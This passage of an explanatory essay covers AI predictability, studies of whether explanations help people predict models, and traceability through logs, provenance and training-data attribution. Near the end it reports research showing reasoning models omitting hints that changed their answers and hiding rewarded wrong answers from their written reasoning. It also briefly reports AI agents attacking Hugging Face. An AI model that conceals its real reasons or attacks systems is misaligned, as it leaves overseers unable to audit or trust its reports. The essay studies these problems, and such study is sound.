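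People are often poor predictors too. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux that Zhou and colleagues summarise, participants' forecasts of an AI's success had a Brier score of about 0.25, against 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. They could have scored 0.25 by answering "50%" every time. They judged the AI as they would a person, so one mistake on an easy question made them distrust it and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much. They therefore tended to give the AI either every task or none.

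### Newer and larger models

The evidence does not show whether the failures of newer models are easier or harder to anticipate. Zhou and colleagues write that it is becoming harder to anticipate when AI systems will give a valid result, but they say this to motivate their research and do not measure any change over time.

The GPT-3 results show why the comparison is difficult. The table also includes p(1 − p), the score someone would get if they knew only each model's average accuracy.

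| Model | Accuracy | Score from average accuracy alone | Assessor's score | Score from the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (350 million parameters) | 52.4% | 0.249 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Babbage (1.3 billion) | 58.0% | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
| Curie (6.7 billion) | 62.5% | 0.234 | 0.130 | 0.108 |
| Davinci (175 billion) | 68.9% | 0.214 | 0.125 | 0.096 |

The assessor's score improved with model size, but so would the score of a forecaster who knew only each model's average failure rate, because the larger models failed less often. The assessor's error was about 58% of that forecaster's for both the smallest model and the largest, so by this measure the largest was no more predictable. The models' own confidence did become somewhat more informative with size, as its error fell from 49% to 45% of the forecaster's.

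These models are several years old, and the findings may not hold for models trained with later methods. Zhou and colleagues report that language models had been getting better calibrated until developers began training them on human preferences, which made their calibration significantly worse. However, ADeLe's success with 15 more recent models suggests that an outside assessor can work well even when a model's own confidence is misleading.

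Failures also become rarer as models improve. If a model gets 99% of a test right, a thousand questions yield only about ten failures for an assessor to learn from, and there may be no record of how the model performs on the harder tasks that people then give it. Developers can use *scaling laws* to predict a language model's average error before they build it, based on its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. But users cannot tell from a forecast of 90% accuracy which questions the next model will get wrong.

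### Arguments that capable systems must be unpredictable

Some researchers think sufficiently capable systems will be unpredictable in principle. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. If someone could predict every decision the system would make, that person could make the same decisions and would be at least as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent.

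Chess gives the argument some intuitive support. An amateur who could foresee every move of a champion program could play those moves herself and be as strong as the program. However, she can confidently predict that the program will beat her. Zhou and colleagues reply similarly that we cannot predict every action of a self-driving car, but need only predict whether it will take us to our destination safely.

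The argument also does not rule out predicting most of a system's actions, only predicting all of them. Predicting a system does not always require matching its intelligence, since an engineer could run an exact copy of a deterministic program in a test environment and see what it does. This would help only if the engineer had the system's future inputs and could run the copy safely.

Greater capability can make outcomes easier to predict. A system that always succeeds has zero unpredictability, because a predictor that always forecasts success is never wrong. A stronger chess program's results may therefore be easier to predict, even though its moves are harder to predict.

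This reply is convincing for chess partly because the rules define the result and exclude most side effects. An instruction to increase a bank's profits has no such rules. An observer might correctly predict that a capable system will raise profits but not foresee that it will mislead customers to do so. Zhou and colleagues would count misleading customers as part of the outcome if someone had included it in the validity indicator. They can therefore answer the claim that nothing useful about a more capable system is predictable, but Yampolskiy's worry still applies to harms that nobody has listed.

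### Prediction without explanation

An assessor can predict what a system will do without an explanation of why it does it. For the fog car, a record of failure on all 200 foggy journeys and success on all 300 clear ones is good evidence about the next foggy journey, whether the cause is the camera, the software or the tyres. ISO/IEC's technical report likewise says that people trust a system if they can infer what it will do in a situation, "even if one cannot explain why it is doing it".

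Zhou and colleagues distinguish explainable AI, which generally looks for the causes of a decision afterwards, from predictable AI, which tries to anticipate results before the system runs. If a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, they think the key question is whether anyone could have foreseen the failure.

Whether explanation is sufficient depends on what people want to predict. Anyone who has the loan formula and the applicant's file can predict the bank's answer with certainty, but not which refusals will rest on false entries, because the formula treats true and false entries alike. A record of past errors would help more in predicting those refusals. If 30% of the missed payments reported by one lender had turned out to belong to someone else, the bank could check that lender's entries before refusing anyone, even if it did not know why the lender made so many mistakes.

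A statistical record is less useful when conditions change. *Beyond the high score* notes that an assessor trained on a different mix of tasks would have learned different weights for the same features. It also warns about assessors that predict success on easy and hard tasks but failure on those in between, a pattern that abilities do not usually follow. Such an assessor may fit its records well and still mislead people about new cases.

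An explanation can help predict what a system will do in conditions it has not yet encountered. If engineers believe that a self-driving car fails in fog because its cameras cannot see far enough, they can predict that it will also fail in thick smoke, even though it has never driven through any. This prediction depends on the explanation being correct. If the real cause was moisture on the sensors, the car might drive through smoke without difficulty and fail on a clear, damp morning.

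## Whether explanations help people predict and correct a system

Most people who receive explanations are not engineers, and only experiments can show whether explanations help them predict a system. Separate experiments are needed to test whether people who can predict a system also notice when it is wrong.

### Simulatability and the loan example

A system is *simulatable* if a person who has an explanation can predict its output on a new input. It is *counterfactually simulatable* if a person who has seen one input, its output and an explanation can predict the output for an altered version of that input. Under both definitions, the person has to predict the system's actual output, even when that output is wrong.

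To test simulatability in the loan case, a researcher could show several past decisions with explanations to people who do not know the formula, then ask them what the bank will decide about a new applicant. To test counterfactual simulatability, the researcher could show them the refused applicant's file (an income of 48 thousand and one missed payment) with one of the bank's two accurate letters, then ask what the bank would have decided if the file had been different.

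| Altered file | Bank's decision | Prediction from "your income was too low" | Prediction from "your file shows a missed payment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60 thousand, one missed payment | Approve (62) | Approve | Refuse |
| Income 48 thousand, none missed | Approve (64) | Refuse | Approve |
| Income 36 thousand, none missed | Refuse (58) | Refuse | Approve |
| Income 60 thousand, two missed | Refuse (54) | Approve | Refuse |

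The factor given in each letter did lower the score, but each letter leads to two wrong predictions out of four. Someone with no letter who always predicted refusal would do equally well.

The result also depends on how the researcher alters the files. If the researcher had changed only the applicant's income, and by large amounts, the first letter would have seemed an excellent explanation. A useful test therefore needs a sensible range of cases.

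### Which explanations improve prediction

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test with 32 students, who made over 2,100 predictions. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another judged from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the test of simulatability, the students:

1. studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations;
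2. predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases;
3. studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations;
4. predicted the new cases again.

The researchers balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so students could not succeed just by working out the true answer.

"Evaluating Explainable AI: Which Algorithmic Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?" compares five types of explanation. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case and lists the features with the most weight. Anchor gives a rule, and the model will very probably give the same output for any case that meets it. The decision boundary method changes a case step by step until the output flips, and the prototype method shows the most similar known case. The fifth type combines the other four.

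Only two of the 20 comparisons were clearly positive. On the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from an average of 71%, with a margin of error of 8.8 points. On the counterfactual tests, prototypes raised it by 9.5 points from an average of 63%, with a margin of 8.6. About one comparison in 20 would pass the usual test of significance by chance alone. Practice may also account for some of the improvement, since everyone saw the explanations in the second round. But the groups were small enough that the study could easily have missed real benefits of the other methods.

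The students' ratings did not show which explanations had helped them on the counterfactual tests. They rated the combined explanations among the best, but these did not clearly improve their predictions.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

One reason to want a simulatable model is that people who know how it works might notice when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

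Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula (the "clear" model) or only its predictions (the "black box"). Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models made identical predictions for nearly all of them, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

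For each apartment in the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers could therefore measure how well the same people predicted the model's output and corrected its errors. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, a flaw that anyone with the formula could in principle have spotted. It priced one test apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom.

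| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Predicting the model | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Best with the clear two-feature model | Worse with clear models |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | Best with the clear two-feature model | Worse with clear models |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants priced every apartment before learning about the model | Not tested | No significant difference |
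| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Not tested | Worse with the clear model, but no significant difference among those who saw the warning |

The improvement in prediction was larger than the harm to correction. A rough conversion of the first experiment's test statistics suggests that the advantage of the clear two-feature model accounted for about 13% of the variance in how well people predicted the model, while seeing the formula accounted for only about 1% of the variance in how far they departed from the mistaken price. In the second and fourth experiments, seeing the formula accounted for about 3% of that variance. The harm was small, but the hope had been that seeing the formula would help people correct the model's mistakes.

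The clear two-feature model also did not make people follow good predictions more closely than the eight-feature black box did. On ordinary apartments, people who had any of the models estimated prices better than those who had none, but they would have done even better by copying the model's price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people failed to correct the model's mistakes. The formula may have distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. They may also have kept their estimates close to the last number they had in mind. People shown the clear two-feature model had correctly guessed that it would give a high price, which may have raised their own estimates. People shown a black box apparently assumed that it would account for the missing bedrooms, so they guessed too low a price for the model, which may have made their own estimates more accurate. The harm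 persisted in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing stage, so the second reason cannot be the whole explanation. The warning largely removed the harm, which supports the first reason. The researchers suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's internals until someone requests them.

The participants were laypeople working with a simple model on one task. The formula did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment because they could see how much weight the model gave to bathrooms. It was useful when looking for flaws in advance, though it distracted people who were pricing apartments one at a time.

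### Accepting wrong advice along with right

Many earlier studies had reported that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with or without it. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%. When the AI is much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it does not help them tell good advice from bad.

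Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as the words that most influenced the AI's judgement. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants.

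On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. The lower accuracy reflects *over-reliance*, in which people accept wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected.

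An explanation can make people worse at catching an AI's errors without changing their average score. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about eight. If an explanation persuades someone to accept one more correct recommendation and one more mistake, her total score stays the same, but she catches one fewer of the AI's errors.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did about 5 points better with an explanation of its answer than without one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see these mistakes and may have learned to rely on the AI less.

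The researchers also tried to prevent over-reliance by showing evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, possibly because people who doubted an answer still had to find the right one. Explanations written by a person instead of an algorithm did not significantly improve accuracy either, so the poor quality of automatic explanations is probably not the whole problem.

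### Language models' explanations of themselves

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary words. These explanations may help people predict what the model will do even if they do not accurately describe how it reached those answers.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied counterfactual simulatability to these explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also say penguins can fly. An explanation's *precision* is the share of such inferences that match the model's actual answers. Its *generality* is the variety of questions for which it implies an answer.

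In one test, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. When asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and correct, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict the second answer.

For yes-or-no questions requiring general knowledge, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models chose which of two replies people would prefer, precision was between 85% and 93%, although GPT-4 replaced the human readers in that test. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations people like may not make those explanations more useful for prediction.

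These figures do not show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made the same predictions without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added that comparison. In the study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the original question. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that may well be due to chance in a study of this size. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

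Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question, and helped little when the alteration changed a condition they had not mentioned. They improved language models' predictions far more than people's, by about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. But on questions that people had also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for human participants.

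### Predictions of 18 models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, and all its predictors were language models. It covered 18 models, including leading ones of the time such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions about people described by a few features, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will resign, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, usually one that differed in one or two features. The test used 7,000 such pairs, drawn from seven datasets.

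Because a predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, this is (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250), or about 35%. The table's last column gives the share of cases in which an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

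| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved prediction by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points for every model tested. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but usefulness showed no clear trend with size among the leading commercial models.

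Two further results make the gains less impressive. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, because they already predicted well without help. And when Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, predictors still achieved about 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a sensible argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it. The rest of the gain, though small, appeared in every family of models, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

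### Helpful on average, misleading in particular cases

An average gain in accuracy is the difference between the number of predictions that explanations correct and the number they spoil. If accuracy rises from 72 to 82 out of 100, the explanations may have corrected ten predictions and spoiled none, or corrected 15 and spoiled five. Someone who relies on the explanation in one of those five cases would be better off not reading it.

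In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a driverless car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to stay on course, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

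Explanations can also make predictions worse in some subjects even when they help on average. The normalised gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

Some failures are due to randomness in the models' answers. But for Qwen 3 32B, explanations achieved a normalised gain of 36%, while always predicting the model's most likely answer would have achieved 78%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause. An explanation may leave out a factor that mattered, as the bank's letter about income does, or state a rule that the model does not consistently follow.

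Readers often cannot tell when an explanation will lead them to a wrong prediction. In Hong and Roth's study, some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because a detail in the explanation persuaded them. One expected the model to call police work dangerous, since its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The small average gains may be useful to someone who makes many predictions and can tolerate some mistakes. They are much less reassuring for a single decision with serious consequences, and Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure gives no guarantee about the worst case.

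### Explaining unexpected behaviour

Questions about patients and employees have a fixed list of features, any of which might matter, but it is harder to predict what will change a model's behaviour in an ordinary conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

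The researchers then asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether edits would change the behaviour. It could read the conversation and, in some conditions, use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. They usually identified both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them. One tool's descriptions stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

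The same types of tool had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers had trained a model to have a hidden quirk. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues cite a method of improving models' explanations that gained 35 points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 points on more general questions. Tests with planted causes may therefore make explanations seem more useful than they ordinarily are.

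Training was more successful. Models trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour became substantially better at it, including on new kinds of prompt, although training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. Anyone with access to a model can also make the edit and see what happens, which is more reliable than any of these predictions. An explanation still helps in deciding which edit to try, since few people would think of renaming a function's inputs unless they suspected that the names were causing the error.

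## Traceability: reconstructing how an output came about

Traceability depends on record-keeping. An engineer who wants to repeat a prompt with one detail changed needs the original prompt and the model that answered it. If the output is months old, both will be available only if somebody kept them.

### What a traceable system should document

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published an influential definition of traceability in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The group asks developers to document the data, how they gathered and labelled it, the algorithms they used and the decisions the system made. These records should let people find out why a decision was wrong and prevent similar mistakes. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, repeats the definition almost word for word.

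The computer scientist Joshua Kroll asks for more in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). He says traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Suppose the bank had designed its loan formula for small credit-card limits, and another department later started using it for mortgages. The records of the data, the formula and the decisions might all look normal, and an investigator would discover the problem only from a record of the formula's intended purpose.

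Software engineers have their own definitions of traceability, and *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) takes several from technical standards. The life-cycle standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines it as the degree to which people can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tasks. A more ambitious definition, from a technical report on configuration management, is the degree to which each element of a product establishes "its reason for existing". *From Traceability to Justifiability* objects that nothing in the records determines whether an element has done this. For example, the bank might have a ticket in which its risk department requested the 8-point penalty for a missed payment. The ticket links the penalty to a request, but someone still has to judge whether 8 points was reasonable.

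Kroll's definition has the same limitation, since records can preserve the reasons people gave even if those reasons were bad. The tracing condition for meaningful human control requires someone to accept responsibility, but neither his definition nor the expert group's does.

People use "tracing" for three different activities: reading the event log of a single run, establishing the provenance of the data and model, and attributing an output to examples in the training data. A company may be able to do one of these very well and the others not at all.

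### Event logs

An event log is a list of time-stamped entries that a program writes automatically as it runs. In the loan case, it might contain the following:

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Application received | Income: 48 thousand |
| 09:14:03 | Credit file requested | Search by name and date of birth |
| 09:14:04 | Credit file received | One missed payment, on a card ending in 3307 |
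| 09:14:05 | Score calculated | Formula version 7; result 56 |
| 09:14:05 | Refusal sent | No officer involved |

The applicant has never had a card ending in 3307, so she can tell that the missed payment is someone else's. The log also shows that the search did not include an address, so it could have returned the file of another person with the same name and date of birth.

An explanation of the score cannot reveal any of this, because the formula receives the number of missed payments but not its source. The log accurately records what the bank received, but it does not prove that the entry is wrong. To find the error, someone has to compare the entry with the applicant's real accounts.

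This works only if somebody decided in advance to record the right details. If the third line had read "one missed payment" without the card number, the applicant would have had nothing to check. Another organisation may also hold some of the records needed. The bank's log contains the entry it received from the credit bureau, but only the bureau's records could show how another person's payment got into her file.

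Engineers can record every input and output of a neural network, and could in principle store every activation in between. But someone could use the resulting billions of numbers to reproduce the calculation without knowing why it led to a particular output.

Logs are also better evidence of what happened than of why it happened. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, but it could say only what their main motive seemed to be (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

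### The provenance of data and models

Suppose the bank raised its penalty for a missed payment from 4 points to 8 on 1 March and scored the applicant on 3 March. Under the old version, she would have scored 40 + 24 − 4 = 60 and received the loan. The investigator could not learn this from a log that contained only "score 56, refused". The investigator also needs to know which version the bank used and how it differed from the previous one.

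Provenance records supply the history of an output. According to *Audit-as-code* (Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan, 2026), an investigator should be able to start from a prediction and recover the exact model, the training run that produced it, the dataset split and the data preparation steps. The model is identified by its *hash*, a short code computed from the contents of the model's file. Changing a single number in the model would almost certainly produce a different hash, so two files with the same hash can be treated as identical.

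With the right model and input, an investigator can run the system again. Rerunning the loan formula always gives the same score. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a different answer. To reproduce the original, the investigator also needs the settings and the *seed*, the number that determines the random choices. Even then, differences in software or hardware can change the result, which is why Muhammad and colleagues also record software versions.

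Provenance often breaks down because systems change faster than their documentation. Muhammad and colleagues point out that companies tend to review documents periodically, while developers may change models, data and prompts with every release. A review can therefore be out of date by the time anyone relies on it. A bank that uses another company's model over the internet is in an even weaker position, because it may know only the model's name, and the supplier may change the model behind it.

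A matching hash is also no evidence that a file's contents are true. The credit file with the wrong payment would have the same hash every time the bank checked it, and the bank could reproduce the refusal exactly.

Muhammad and colleagues rate traceability and explainability separately, each from 0 to 1, and base a system's readiness on the lower rating, adjusted for risk. A system rated 0.9 for traceability and 0.3 for explainability therefore counts as 0.3, whereas an average would give 0.6. This rule is a design choice rather than a finding, but it sensibly prevents a company from making up for missing explanations with excellent records, or the reverse.

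### Attribution to training examples

Logs and provenance records do not show which training examples led a model to a particular answer. Developers may know that a model was trained on a certain collection of documents without knowing whether any one of them affected that answer.

The most direct way to define that difference is to imagine training the model again without the example. Let f be the output of interest, such as a score or the probability of an answer. If θ(S) stands for the parameters that result from training on the dataset S, the *influence* of an example z is

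f(θ(S)) − f(θ(S without z))

Suppose the bank had learned its penalty from the records of past borrowers, and that without one borrower's record the penalty would have been 7.9 points instead of 8. The refused applicant would then have scored 56.1 instead of 56, so that borrower's influence on her score is −0.1. The borrower's income and history may have been completely different from hers.

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every example, so researchers estimate the result. The classical estimate, for a dataset of n examples, is

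influence of z ≈ −(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's error on the example, and −∇L(z) is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters during training. H measures how strongly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place, so multiplying by H⁻¹ estimates how far they move. Multiplying by ∇f then converts that movement into a change in the output.

The estimate assumes that training has settled at a point where small changes behave predictably, which is doubtful for large networks. H is also far too large to compute exactly. Random differences between two training runs may change an output more than any single example does. *TRAK* (2023) makes the problem manageable by compressing the gradients and averaging over several trained models.

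*TRAK* also tested its method on *fact tracing*, the task of finding the training examples that cause a language model to produce a given fact. Researchers further trained a model on a set of abstracts and selected the facts it could state only after this training, so it must have learned them from the abstracts. A simple text search was better than TRAK at finding abstracts that contained the fact. But when the researchers retrained the model without the abstracts TRAK had picked, its accuracy on those facts fell further than when they left out the ones found by the search, which suggests that the model did not always learn a fact from the abstracts that stated it.

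This matters for tools that trace outputs by matching text. The best known is OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which searches the trillions of tokens used to train the Allen Institute for AI's open models. It looks for the longest passages of an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them. For speed, it uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Each comparison rules out half of the remaining list, as when looking up a word in a dictionary, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons.

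A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that the model produced it because of the matching document. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it even if the document at the top of the list had been missing. A document can also influence an answer without sharing a phrase with it, as the past borrower's record influenced the applicant's score.

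Small changes can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, so a long copied passage breaks up into short fragments that many other programs contain. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens, its average score for ranking the true source near the top was about 30 to 45 points out of 100 lower than the other method's.

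Matches may also be concentrated in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. Little of the text matched the training data, and of the tokens that did, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Some of this difference is expected, because a decision contains far fewer words than the reasoning before it. Still, a user trying to trace the verdict would have learned mostly where some of the surrounding phrases appear in the training data.

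Both approaches need access to the training data, and influence estimates also need the model's parameters. Most leading developers publish neither, so outsiders cannot use either approach to attribute their models' answers.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act concentrates on event logs. Three of its articles divide responsibility for them between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it.

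| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can log events automatically over its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs that are under its control |

Under Articles 19 and 26 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The time limit could matter a great deal to the refused applicant, because a false entry can stay on a credit file for years and she may not discover it until long after six months have passed.

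The bank will not have to comply with the duties until December 2027, because they were postponed along with the other high-risk requirements. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms the postponement for record-keeping.

Article 12 is rather general about what the logs must contain. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, it requires them to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. All three concern the system's behaviour over time. The logs may well also help an individual find out how the system reached a decision about her, but that is not one of the listed purposes.

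The Act lists specific details to be logged only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, the logs of these systems must at least include when each use began and ended, the database the system checked the input against, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar list for credit scoring would have required the bank to record which file it had consulted. Under the current Act, a bank could argue that a log of scores, errors and version changes is enough, but no one could detect the misattributed payment from such a log.

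Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC has been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging that covers what logging functions should be able to do and includes a common information model for the events they record. If the bank and the credit bureau both adopted such a model, investigators could more easily follow an entry from one company's records to the other's. The drawback of more detailed logs is that they contain personal data that the bank must protect and may not keep indefinitely.

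### Why a model's written reasoning is not a log

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Saving this text may not give a reliable record of how the model reached its conclusion, even though the text resembles a log because it appears in order and often names the considerations that led to the answer.

Logging software writes an entry because an event has occurred. When the loan formula subtracts 8 points, the software records the subtraction, even if it makes the bank look bad. A language model, however, generates its reasoning the way it generates all its text, one token at a time, and nothing checks that reasoning against the activations that produced it.

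Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a simple example of a model's explanation differing from its computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to record how the answer came about than an explanation written afterward, because the model uses that text as input when it generates the answer. A mistake in an early step can therefore lead to a wrong answer. But even when the reasoning helps cause the answer, it can omit something that influenced the answer more.

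Another team at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option, for example a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the option in the hint.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

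Since only the hint changed, it very probably caused the switch, apart from some random variation that the researchers corrected for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint was information the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models disclosed hints less often on harder questions. Training that rewarded correct answers made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

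In a related experiment, the researchers trained models in environments that rewarded choosing a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. In those five, an auditor who relied on that reasoning would almost always have missed this.

A model can follow a simple hint without writing out any reasoning about it, so these rates do not mean that 60% to 75% of all written reasoning is false. METR used more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) and found that when a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, the reasoning nearly always showed that it had. Written reasoning is therefore more reliable evidence about long calculations than about small influences, such as the effect of an applicant's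 surname on the output of a bank's model.

Findings from 2026 give further reasons for caution about treating a model's explanation as a record of how its output came about. Mayne and colleagues' predictors did almost as well with another model's explanation as with the model's own, so an explanation may help with prediction without being such a record. Another bank's log, for example, would be useless for reconstructing this applicant's refusal. The method that Karvonen and colleagues cite worked far better on planted hints than on more general questions, so even a model that had learned to disclose hints might not disclose its other reasons.

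Saved reasoning can still be worth keeping because it accurately records what the model wrote and can help investigators decide what to test. To find out whether the surname mattered, they would have to change it and run the model again.

### Precondition or fallback

Two common claims about traceability seem to conflict: that a system must be traceable before anyone can explain it, and that traceability is the fallback when nobody can. The High-Level Expert Group makes a version of both in its guidelines. It says that traceability facilitates explainability, and it also recommends traceability as an alternative measure for "black box" systems whose outputs cannot always be explained.

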